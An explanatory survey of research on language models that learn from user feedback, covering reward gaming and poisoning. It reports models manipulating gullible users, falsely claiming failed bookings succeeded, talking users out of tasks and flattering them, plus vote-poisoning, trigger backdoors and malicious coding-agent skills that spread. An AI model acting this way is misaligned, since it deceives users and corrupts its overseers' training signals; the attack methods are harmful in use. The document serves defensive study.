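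The learners were small Qwen3 language models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. Each worked through 30 tasks a day. At night, a judge decided which attempts were good enough to learn from, and the system trained a small set of additional weights on those attempts and on recent examples from previous nights. Kongsilp calls each such run a life and carried out 127 of them, lasting from a few days to a year. Most took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model searches for a product and buys it. Kongsilp scored each life from 0 to 100 on shopping tasks outside the training data.

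The first experiment compared judges over 14 days.

| Who decides what to learn from | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 |
| The user's verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model, from its record of the attempt | 27 |
| The model, also given the user's words | 23 |
| Nobody (no learning) | 14 |

The models that judged themselves improved for about a week and then declined. In a separate year-long test, five runs in which the model was the judge and could see the user's words averaged 52 around day 6 and 5 at the end of the year. A single run that learned from the true outcome ended at 61.

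Kongsilp then built a separate judge, a frozen model that was given the user's request and reaction but not the result. The second version of this judge was tested with simulated users who reacted more realistically, including some who gave up politely. Three of its five lives collapsed to scores between 0 and 3 after the first night. In each of those three, the judge had labeled one to three polite give-ups as successes. Collapse in WebShop means that the model stopped buying. Collapsed models bought something in 4 percent of test tasks, compared with 19 percent for untrained models and 99 percent for models trained on true outcomes.

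The third version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. In a test on recorded reactions, it classified 1.0 percent of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8 percent for the second version. The test isn't independent, because the third version's training guide contained an example almost identical to one of these give-ups. Four of its five lives scored between 53 and 60 on day 14 but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60. The fifth collapsed after learning from one give-up on the first night.

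In the four surviving lives, only 2 to 10 percent of the lessons over the 60 days were failed attempts, so false lessons don't easily explain the fade. A shortage of lessons may be the cause, since these lives took in about two a day, while those trained on true outcomes took in about 20. However, lives with even fewer lessons had kept their gains for two weeks in an earlier experiment. To test this explanation, Kongsilp suggests limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day.

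### When the user can't see the result

The users in WebShop knew what the model had bought, but customers in τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service test, can't see the result, which is a change in a database. They often thanked the agent sincerely after it had broken a rule or left the task undone. The judge read these reactions correctly, but 80 percent of the conversations it accepted as lessons were failures.

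Some of this follows from how rarely the models succeeded. In retail tasks, before any learning, the judge accepted 50 percent of successful conversations and only 6 percent of failed ones. But if 11 in 100 attempts succeed, the judge accepts five or six good lessons and about five bad ones. A judge that looks reliable when tested on equal numbers of successes and failures can therefore give a weak model training data that is about half failures. In airline tasks, the reactions were misleading, and the judge accepted 6 percent of successes and 30 percent of failures. In some of these tasks, the right response is to refuse the customer's request.

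Over 30 days, the share of all test tasks that the larger models completed fell from 23 to 4 percent. When they learned only from true successes, it fell to 13 percent. Nearly three quarters of those lessons came from airline tasks, and performance declined in the other two areas. With three lives in each group, the gap between 4 and 13 percent isn't statistically significant. Kongsilp also had no comparison group of τ²-bench lives without learning.

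Across 97 WebShop lives, the share of failed attempts among the lessons correlated at −0.81 with the score on day 14. This is partly circular, because a collapsed model can produce only failures as lessons. Excluding the lives judged by true outcomes weakens the correlation to −0.61. The first night gives stronger evidence because all lives start at about the same level. Of the 20 lives that used one of the separate judges, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had learned nothing at all. A life learned from at most six attempts on its first night, so a single failure meant a contamination rate of at least 17 percent.

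### Models that treat easily misled users differently

Kongsilp's models imitated attempts that seemed to please users. With a stronger training method, a model can also learn which users are easy to please by harmful means. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its own answers.

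In one setting, which resembled therapy, "gameable" users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful desires such as drug use, while other users rewarded sound advice. The user descriptions contained hints about which users were gameable, for instance that someone was gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour among them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result didn't depend on the exact wording of the hints.

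Only 2 percent of users in this experiment are gameable and give harmful ratings. But nearly all the relevant feedback from users who share their traits is harmful, so a model that can recognise those traits learns to answer those users differently. The gameable users have the same effect as a targeted attack, although they aren't trying to corrupt anything.

Another setting had a flaw like the one in τ²-bench. The chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see that. Training led the chatbot to claim that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped most of the false claims, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by questioning whether the weather was suitable. Repeated training had the same effect as an attacker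 who knows the filter, because it reinforced whatever the filter let through.

Mixing in standard safety data also did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75 percent of the total. The added data improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, which made the problem harder to detect. When 2 percent of users were gameable, the model scored almost the same as the original on tests for flattery and toxic language.

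The users in these experiments were language models given instructions, and Williams and colleagues concede that the simulated feedback isn't representative of real users. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users behaves this way. Some of those users might do so on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) examines that kind of vote poisoning.

### If the model can't tell users apart

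Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, studied what happens when users' wishes are hidden. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in conversations with simulated users, using the users' emotional reactions as the reward. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of such users from 0 to 50 percent, then tested the models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and the community votes on who was at fault.

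The original model told 34 percent of the posters who were at fault that they weren't in the wrong. Training without validation-seeking users left this figure almost unchanged. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of such users raised it by 3 to 4 points. Explicitly asking for honesty helped only a little. The rate rose by an average of 11 points for posters who asked and 13 points for those who didn't.

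The trained models could still distinguish between people at fault and people who weren't, but they supported both groups more often. When the experimenters revealed each user's goal during training, the models instead learned to support nearly everyone who wanted validation and became more critical of most others. This resembles the targeting that Williams and colleagues found.

If a model can identify the users who give distorted feedback, the harm is therefore concentrated on them and barely shows in an average; otherwise, their feedback affects everyone's answers. Zhang, Xie and colleagues tested mainly one family of models. They used language models to classify the answers and checked those classifications against human judgements on 150 replies. They found the same tendency in five of six published models trained for empathy, although those models also differ from their originals in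 other ways.

### Real users who reward a goodbye

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of Meta AI's answers would receive a heart, and used its predictions as one of three rewards for a chatbot. Users gave hearts to about one message in a thousand. In a live test with real users, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28 percent more of them, or about 280 extra hearts per million messages.

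The chatbot also said "bye" more often, sometimes in the middle of a conversation. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent, and the chatbot asked about half as many follow-up questions. People tend to give hearts when they end a friendly chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The users gave these hearts sincerely because they liked the whole conversation, but the reward model learned to score the goodbye itself highly.

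*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) found similar biases while improving language models in production. Users often left a useful clarifying question unrated and gave a thumbs-up only to the final answer, which favoured long answers over questions. The paper concluded that models predicting such signals were unsuitable as a direct training target, and used them only as additional scores for ranking candidate answers.

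These errors don't fit the independence assumption, because they depend on what the model did. Methods for detecting bad users also miss them. Ju and colleagues' filter compares a user with a model trained on everyone's labels, so it can't detect a mistake that nearly everyone makes. If five customers all thank an agent for a cancellation that never happened, the rater model measures perfect agreement. A robust loss wouldn't help either, because the thanks are neither rare nor extreme.

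An operator who can check outcomes independently is in a much better position. Checking 20 randomly chosen lessons from Kongsilp's τ²-bench lives would have shown that about 16 were failures. Targeted harm takes more checking. If 2 percent of users receive harmful advice, an operator has to review conversations with about 150 randomly chosen users for a 95 percent chance of including at least one who received it.

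## Experiments on poisoned votes and stored skills in language models

A chatbot's users can write prompts and vote on the answers, but they can't edit its training data. *LLM Hypnosis* tested whether prompts and votes are enough to make a model repeat a falsehood. The researchers simulated the records an attacker would leave, mixed them with ordinary ratings and trained a model on the mixture. They then asked the model about the falsehood in plain words, without the attacker's prompts.

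### How votes change a model

The researchers used two training methods, both of which compare the model with a frozen copy of itself from before training, the reference model. For a given answer, the comparison is

r = log(probability under the current model / probability under the reference model)

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) learns from single answers with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Its loss for one vote is

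1 − σ(v · β · (r − z))

where v is +1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote, σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and z measures how far the model as a whole has drifted from the reference. The constant β sets the scale. An upvote makes the answer more probable and a downvote makes it less probable. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of answers in which the user preferred one to the other. Its loss, −log σ(β(r_preferred − r_rejected)), shrinks as the gap between the two widens.

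These experiments set β to 0.1, so the slope of the KTO loss with respect to r is at most 0.025. Like absolute error, KTO therefore limits the influence of a single vote, but not the combined influence of many votes in the same direction.

### What the votes taught

The researchers first let the attacker write the answers as well, to see how much this kind of training can teach. They trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and checked their results on Qwen 2.5-7B. They poisoned 10 percent of the 2,000 examples and took the rest from a public collection of rated answers. After KTO training, the model chose the falsehood in 97 percent of multiple-choice trials and stated it in 93 percent of open answers. Its score on a short test of general ability hardly changed, going from 63.2 percent to 62.9.

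An ordinary user first has to get the model to produce the falsehood. In the experiments, the attacker used prompts that led the model to give sometimes a true statement and sometimes a false one, and rewarded the false one. Zephyr produced the false statement in 68 percent of trials, Qwen in 47 percent, and GPT-5, a commercial model the researchers queried but did not train, in 43 percent. Training on the votes makes the false statement more likely in these contrived conversations, and some of the increase carries over to plain questions on the same subject.

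The table gives the results for 200 poisoned examples among 2,000.

| Falsehood | Chosen in two-option questions | Produced in open answers |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal is real | 51% or 65%, depending on the prompt | The model kept to its earlier answers |
| False financial news | 81% | The model kept to its earlier answers |
| Code that omits a security check | 53% | 60% |

Before training, the model chose the claim about the invented animal in 5 percent of questions. A model guessing between two options would choose the claim about half the time, so a result of 51 percent means that the model no longer rejected the claim, not that it treated it as true. The 65 percent result came from prompts that also contained the question the researchers asked later.

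Poisoning with the financial news still worked at lower ratios. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false headline on 73 percent of questions. Without any poisoned examples, the figure was 34 percent, because small models often invent answers to vague financial questions.

Open answers were much harder to change. For the animal and the news, training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples had no effect, even with up to 40 percent of the examples poisoned. In a preliminary test where 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, the falsehood appeared in 16 percent of answers. Insecure code was easier to induce, probably because the model could already write it and the votes only had to make it do so more often. A small voting campaign is therefore a more realistic threat to how a coding assistant writes code than to what a chatbot says about the world.

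DPO was also much less vulnerable than KTO. The model trained with DPO on the same data chose the invented animal in 11 percent of two-option questions and described it as real in 5 percent of open answers. *LLM Hypnosis* calls this comparable to KTO, but 11 percent is much closer to the original rate of 5 percent than to KTO's 51 or 65 percent.

The researchers didn't attack a production pipeline, and companies may filter or weight votes in ways that outsiders can't see. The researchers contacted major providers about the weakness. They also didn't model user accounts. One person could cast 200 votes only if the operator accepted that many from a single user or the person had several accounts.

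### Why a filter may accept these votes

Most defences against poisoning try to detect unusual data, but the attacker here presses the same button as everyone else. The model wrote the text being voted on, so a check for improbable or badly written text is likely to pass it. Limiting the size of updates does not help much either, because r and z are zero for every answer before training starts, and KTO therefore gives a false upvote the same initial weight as an honest one.

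Comparing the votes with other people's doesn't help either if nobody else has voted on the subject. Few honest users ask about an animal that doesn't exist, so the contamination rate among votes on that animal is close to 100 percent even when the attacker casts only 1 percent of all votes. The researchers explain their results in a similar way, saying that the false votes all push in one direction and ordinary votes don't counteract them because they concern other things. Scoring users by their other votes would miss an attacker who votes sensibly on everything else.

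The repetition is easy to spot, because two hundred conversations are about an animal that no other user has mentioned, and each prompt already contains the sentence that wins the upvote. An operator could cap the votes from any one account or topic, or ignore votes on answers that only repeat part of the prompt. The models in *LLM Hypnosis* were trained without such rules. An attacker with many accounts could get around the per-account cap, and a rumour about a large company would be harder to spot than one about an imaginary animal because honest users ask about the company too.

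### Whether the number or the share matters

More data from honest users makes a model safer if an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, but not if a fixed number of examples is enough. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested which applies to language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained the models from scratch, using proportionally more text for larger models. The poisoned documents contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and the attack counted as successful if the finished model wrote gibberish after the phrase but behaved normally otherwise.

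The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The researchers also resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 percent. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. Further training on only clean data slowly weakened the effect, which matters for a model that keeps learning after an attack ends.

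Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where they taught a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. But they always used equal numbers of poisoned examples and harmful requests that the model refused, and varied only the number of harmless examples independently. The poisoned share was therefore always one half among harmful requests and 100 percent among requests with the trigger. The harmless examples diluted the poison but gave no information about the trigger, just as the examples with x = 0 gave no information about the slope in the regression proof.

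These attackers also had more power than voters do, because they wrote the poisoned text themselves and chose a trigger that honest documents don't contain. The 250-document figure is therefore weak evidence of how many votes an attacker would need.

Later work shows that clean data can help an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a small model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pass on a trait to a copy of itself through such data. A copy trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written without the instruction, for users with other names or none, the copy answered in German to 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

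Their explanation is that the lists for Michael can't show whether the German belongs to the name or to the task of continuing numbers. Clean lists rule out the task. A simple regression model puts the strength of the learned trait at

1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the strength is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean ones. If the clean examples are unrelated, it stays at 0.03.

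The number of poisoned examples still matters. The model needed about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones to learn the trait. More clean data weakened the effect again once the average training batch contained less than one poisoned example. An operator who trains a test model on suspicious data alone may therefore wrongly conclude that the data is harmless.

Other results suggest that an attack's success depends on the share of data that is poisoned, rather than the number of poisoned examples. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Rando and Tramèr in which poisoning less than about 5 percent of the preference data did not produce a trigger that worked on all harmful requests. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that mixing in clean data can weaken an attack, but only if the defender has enough trustworthy data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026),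 a model's sensitivity to poisoning depended on its size and how far it had been trained, so even if an attack needs a constant number of poisoned examples, that number may hold only under similar training conditions.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the clean examples are about. Clean data on other subjects hardly dilute an attack, so its success depends on the number of poisoned examples. If the clean data contradict the false claim, they do dilute the attack, and the share of poisoned examples among those about the claim matters. The ordinary votes in *LLM Hypnosis* were mostly on other subjects, so the experiment with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 doesn't show how many honest votes on the same question would cancel 100 false ones.

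### A guarantee that grows with the square root of the number of users

An operator can also learn from votes without training on the text that users voted on. *Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that makes small random changes to a model and compares the new version with an earlier one. In the variant analysed for poisoning, users vote on which of the two models they prefer. The algorithm receives only the result, a single bit per comparison, so a false sentence in one user's conversation can't enter the training data.

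Suppose s people vote in each comparison, an adversary falsifies up to m of the votes, and the algorithm makes b comparisons. Labiad and colleagues prove that the probability of ending up with a different model because of the false votes is at most

b · (2m + 1) / √(2πs)

The square root comes from the random variation in honest votes. If 10,000 people like two versions equally well, the number who vote for the first typically differs from 5,000 by about 50. With a million people, it differs from 500,000 by about 500. A few false votes are unlikely to decide the result unless the honest vote is extremely close.

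| Voters per comparison | Square root | Bound for 1 comparison with 10 false votes | Bound for 150 comparisons with 1 false vote each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 8.4% | Above 100%, so no guarantee |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.84% | 18% |

With a hundred times as many users, an attacker needs about ten times as many false votes, so the share of votes that must be false falls from around 1 percent to 0.1 percent for a single comparison. Over b comparisons with s users voting in each, Labiad and colleagues estimate that a significant effect takes roughly √s/b false votes per round. For 150 comparisons, a typical number in their experiments, that is less than one false vote among 10,000 users and about seven among a million. To push the bound below 5 percent with one false vote per round, the operator would need about 13 million voters in every comparison.

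The real risk may be much lower, because the proof assumes the worst case, in which two versions are equally popular in every round. If 55 percent of 10,000 honest users prefer one version, an attacker has to reverse 500 votes to produce a tie. The formula also counts every change in the final model, including harmless ones.

The guarantee applies only to this kind of method and assumes that the honest votes in each comparison are independent. It doesn't cover KTO or DPO, which train on the rated text itself. It counts votes rather than people, so someone with seven accounts counts as seven attackers. The method also learns slowly. In one set of tests on school maths problems, 150 comparisons improved three small models by an average of 0.3 to 2.9 percentage points. Those tests used known correct answers instead of votes, so they didn't check the protection against poisoned votes, which rests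 on the proof.

### Agents that copy malicious code into their own libraries

Some coding agents, which are language models that carry out programming tasks, learn by saving small programs called skills instead of changing their weights. When a new task arrives, the agent looks up the stored skills whose descriptions best match the task, uses them as examples to write a new skill, and adds the new skill to its library. Some libraries also accept contributions from the public.

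Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EVOMAL*, studied an attacker who can only publish skills in such a library and can't see the agent's tasks or instructions. The attack works if the agent reads a published skill and copies the harmful part into a new skill of its own, even if it never runs the published one. The attacker encourages this copying by surrounding the harmful code with text and structure that make it look like a required component.

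Researchers placed eight malicious skills in a library with 232 harmless ones and gave agents 153 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark. Across six models, the agent wrote and saved a new malicious skill on 20.3 to 41.8 percent of the tasks. By the end, the library held 4.9 to 9.0 times as many malicious skills as at the start. The copied code ran in nearly every case. The researchers ran the experiment in an isolated environment and used harmless stand-ins for real malware.

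Even without the disguise, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model with the highest rate, copied malicious code on 11.1 percent of tasks. When the attacker rewrote the descriptions to suit one kind of task, the rate for another model reached 86.7 percent, though on only 15 tasks.

The test conditions favoured copying because the agent had to write a reusable tool for every task, and the researchers had selected tasks for which such tools were useful. The rate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro was 41.8 percent on the selected tasks and 25.8 percent on all 500 tasks in the benchmark. However, the attack worked at similar rates in two widely used agent programs, OpenHands and Claude Code.

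Wu and colleagues also tested whether the number of malicious skills or their share of the library matters more. In the library of 232 harmless skills, one malicious skill produced an attack success rate of 19.6 percent, eight produced 41.8 percent and sixteen only 43.1 percent. Keeping eight malicious skills but cutting the harmless ones to 64 raised the rate to 60.1 percent. They conclude that the share predicts success better than the number does, because the agent reads only the five best-matching skills and a malicious skill must outrank harmless ones to be read. As with votes, the harmless entries that matter are those on the same subject, so a large library of unrelated skills would offer little protection.

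### When the infection outlives the attack

In the regression examples, a false reading loses influence as honest ones arrive. A malicious skill can instead gain influence, because each copy can serve as a template for more. The researchers tested this by letting the library evolve for five rounds. In each round they replaced half of the skills that the attacker hadn't planted, and after the first round they removed the planted ones. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the agent was still writing malicious skills on 68 percent of tasks in the fifth round. The infection persisted in three of the six models, disappeared immediately in two, and slowly declined in the last.

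They explain the difference with a formula like those for the spread of a disease. The average number of new malicious skills that each existing one produces per round is

ρ = c · q · φ

where q is how often agents retrieve the skill, c is the chance that they copy it after retrieving it, and φ is the share of copies that survive the replacement of old skills. If agents retrieve a skill six times per round, copy it half the time and keep half of the copies, ρ is 1.5 and the infection grows. If they retrieve it three times, ρ is 0.75 and it dies out.

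DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied malicious code most readily, but the infection disappeared as soon as the planted skills were gone. The skills it wrote were so specialised that later tasks seldom retrieved them, whereas those written by Qwen3-Coder-Next were general enough to be retrieved repeatedly. The formula had predicted that the infection would persist in DeepSeek-V4-Pro as well. Wu and colleagues suspect that the copies competed for the five places. The formula does not account for such competition.

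### The counter-prompt and quarantine

The operator therefore has to remove the attacker's contributions and also search the agent's own skills. Automatic detection was unreliable. One code scanner caught 85 percent of the malicious copies, but only 7 percent after the attacker changed a single line. A classifier designed to detect hidden instructions flagged all eight planted skills, but also 47 percent of the harmless ones.

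A counter-prompt worked much better. In four lines, the operator tells the agent to distrust any demand in a retrieved skill to copy part of that skill, and to leave that part out. The counter-prompt reduced the rate of new malicious skills to at most 1.8 percent for all six models in the main test. The rate also stayed at or below 1.3 percent when the attacker reworded the demand or made the harmful code look essential to the program. The highest rate in any test was 6.7 percent, or one task out of 15. Agents completed about as many tasks as before, but they copied useful code from harmless skills somewhat less often.

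The counter-prompt depends on the model following an instruction, and it mainly targets the disguise around the harmful code. A stricter option is to quarantine every new skill until a trusted person or system reviews and signs it. Agents can't retrieve unsigned skills, so copies can't spread. A malicious skill that gets past the reviewer can still infect individual tasks. The agent also can't build on what it has just learned until the reviewer approves it.

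## What deployed systems that learned from users have shown

Most evidence about attacks on live systems comes from the companies that run them. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known case, but it reveals little about online learning.

### Tay and "repeat after me"

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and took it offline after it posted racist and sexist messages within a day. People often cite it as a model that hostile users retrained. According to Fortune (2016), Microsoft said at launch that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it and would record conversations to tailor its language to each person. This description could fit a model that updates after every message, one that is retrained nightly, or one that stores a profile of each user without changing its weights.

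The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016), a student newspaper, reported a simpler fault: anyone could make Tay repeat a message by tweeting "repeat after me" at it. A program can repeat messages without learning anything. A Microsoft spokesperson, quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". The company's head of research wrote that it had prepared for many types of abuse but had overlooked this specific attack.

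eWeek also reported that Tay went on to produce offensive messages of its own. That could be a sign of learning, but a model with fixed weights also adapts its replies to the current conversation. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 is an example. Its weights didn't change while people talked to it, yet reviewers judged 2.4 percent of its messages inappropriate in hostile conversations, compared with 0.6 percent in others. Better evidence of poisoning would be that Tay became more offensive towards people who hadn't provoked it. The public statements quoted here don't address this, so Tay is a documented case of abuse but not of poisoning.

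### Spammers who vote "not spam"

Bursztein's *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), an overview based on his anti-abuse work at Google, describes spammers who reported huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate to shift Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes made legitimate mail look like spam, whereas these spammers wanted their own mail to look legitimate. They chose which messages to mislabel and when, so this was chosen-location corruption.

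Bursztein doesn't mention how many false reports the spammers sent, how often Google retrained the filter or whether any attempt succeeded. The four attempts are also only the ones Google noticed, and large attempts are the easiest to notice.

Bursztein recommends three safeguards to operators but does not say which of them Gmail used. The first is to prevent a small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large share of the training data. An operator can cap the number of reports from each user or give each further report less weight. For example, if a user's nth report has a weight of 1/n, 1,000 reports from one account count for about as much as 7.5 reports from separate accounts. But 1,000 accounts that send one report each keep their full weight. Bursztein notes that limits on accounts and addresses have helped create a black market in both.

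The second safeguard is a dark launch, in which the new version of a classifier runs on the same traffic as the old one, unseen by users, so that the operator can compare their decisions. The third is a "golden dataset" of known attacks and ordinary content that every new version must classify correctly before release. It can reveal that the filter has become worse at classifying familiar spam but, like RONI's test samples, can miss an attack that affects only messages nobody has collected yet.

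Bursztein also describes attacks that use feedback to harm others. In 2017, a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its rank in two app stores. He advises operators not to let feedback trigger penalties directly, and not to assume that whoever benefits from fake feedback is responsible for it. Google had seen attackers add fake support to legitimate content so that Google would penalise its owner. Similarly, if a filter discards all of a café's reviews after detecting fake praise, a competitor could post fake praise to get the real reviews discarded.

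### Hostile conversations and unreliable votes

Meta published much more detail about BlenderBot 3, which it opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) called the chatbot an agent that continually learns, but explained in a footnote that they would train it in large batches, not update it online. A classifier and a keyword list screened messages from both the user and the chatbot. If they flagged a message as unsafe, the chatbot changed the subject. Shuster and colleagues also planned to filter the training data by user.

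In a later paper, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), Xu, Ju and colleagues analysed 227,637 of these conversations, from the launch to mid-November. They called a conversation adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5 percent of its messages, a cut-off they acknowledge is fairly arbitrary. By this rule, 60,128 conversations, or 26 percent, were adversarial. In a conversation of average length, 23 messages, two flagged messages were enough, and in one with fewer than 20, one was enough. The 26 percent therefore includes conversations with people who were briefly rude or whom the classifier misjudged, as well as with determined trolls.

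A hostile conversation also doesn't mean the user's vote was false. Three crowdworkers, separate from the users who had voted, judged each sampled chatbot message. The table gives the share of messages that a majority of the three rated good.

| User's vote on the message | Number of messages | Rated good, standard conversations | Rated good, adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,637,942 | 84.8% | 76.6% |
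| Thumbs up | 51,338 | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Thumbs down, off topic | 21,584 | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Thumbs down, nonsensical | 26,747 | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Thumbs down, inappropriate | 2,272 | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Thumbs down, other reason | 5,195 | 71.1% | 65.9% |

If the samples are representative, the crowdworkers would have disagreed with about 10 percent of all upvotes and 49 percent of all downvotes. The downvotes are still informative, because the crowdworkers rated 82.5 percent of the messages without votes as good, a much higher share than for downvoted messages. The crowdworkers disagreed with users almost as often in standard conversations as in adversarial ones, and about four fifths of the votes came from standard conversations, so most of the disputed votes came from users who showed no sign of hostility. Some of those users may have been right, since they knew what they had wanted from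 the chatbot.

Xu and colleagues used the votes to train a reward model. Applying the user filter from the earlier troll experiments to the votes raised the model's accuracy from 80.7 to 82.0 percent. A reward model trained instead on 22,928 crowdworker labels reached 88.8 percent, although there were about four times as many user votes. Adding the filtered votes to those labels raised accuracy only to 89.2 percent. The comparison favours the crowdworkers, because crowdworkers also labelled the test messages. The gain from filtering doesn't establish that the filter removed trolls, because removing honest users with unusual tastes would also have brought the reward model closer to the crowdworkers' opinions.

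The improved chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, learned from messages that the reward model and a safety classifier had labelled. Xu and colleagues discarded positive examples from users who had produced unsafe messages. In a test on 213 harmless conversations, crowdworkers rated 94.4 percent of the new chatbot's replies as good, compared with 85.3 percent of the original's. In a small live test of 957 conversations, users gave a thumbs up to 3.47 percent of the new chatbot's messages and 2.12 percent of the original's. Xu and colleagues didn't train a full-size version without the user filter, so the filter's share of the improvement is unknown.

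Learning from good and bad ratings alone didn't make the chatbot safer. In tests with a smaller version, the share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations fell from 64.2 to 59.8 percent. It rose above 99 percent when the researchers added examples of the chatbot declining unsafe topics and examples that discouraged it from declining harmless ones.

Hostility also depended on publicity. A small advertising trial before the launch had attracted far fewer adversarial conversations. After news reports and social media posts about the chatbot, many users wanted to discuss divisive politics or Meta's chief executive. Many robust algorithms require an estimate of the contamination rate, and an operator who had based that estimate on the trial would probably have set it too low for the weeks after launch.

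### A harmful update without an attacker

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI describes the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had released five major updates since May 2024, each after new training and testing, so the model wasn't learning continuously.

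During training, the model wrote responses and received a reward that combined several signals, such as whether a response was correct, safe and likely to please. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery until then. It also says user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

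A small change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while user votes score the flattering answer two points higher. If votes make up 20 percent of the reward, the honest answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. At 40 percent, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, and training reinforces flattery. OpenAI hasn't published the actual reward weights. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations, so it's uncertain how much the votes contributed.

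Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, while the small group of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted the A/B test over the experts and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a weak check for flattery because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. If users prefer flattery, training on their votes increases it, and the increase then looks like an improvement in a test based on their votes.

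OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Late on Sunday, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It also added tests for flattery, planned trials with volunteers before some releases, and committed to blocking a release over behavioural problems even if A/B tests looked good.

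The votes were apparently sincere, as were the hearts that Meta AI's users gave to goodbyes, so filtering out trolls wouldn't have prevented this failure.

### Models updated within hours

Some companies now learn from users much faster. The code editor Cursor has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept or ignore. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, September 2025) describes how the company trains Tab on these decisions with reinforcement learning. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so each cycle covers at least 25 million. Jain wrote that most other companies used fixed datasets or paid labellers and released new language models only every few months.

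In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model learns to make suggestions that have more than a 25 percent chance of acceptance. Training with the full reward, which also considers the length of the suggestion and possible later edits, led to 21 percent fewer suggestions and a 28 percent higher acceptance rate.

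The 25 percent threshold would also make false acceptances more effective. If honest users always reject some insecure code, attackers could make its average reward positive by submitting just over a quarter of the responses to it, whereas a majority vote would require more than half. If honest users accept the code 20 percent of the time, attackers need only about 6 percent of the responses. Attackers would first have to get Tab to suggest the code, as in the vote-poisoning experiments. Cursor's full reward may also behave differently. Jain doesn't discuss malicious users.

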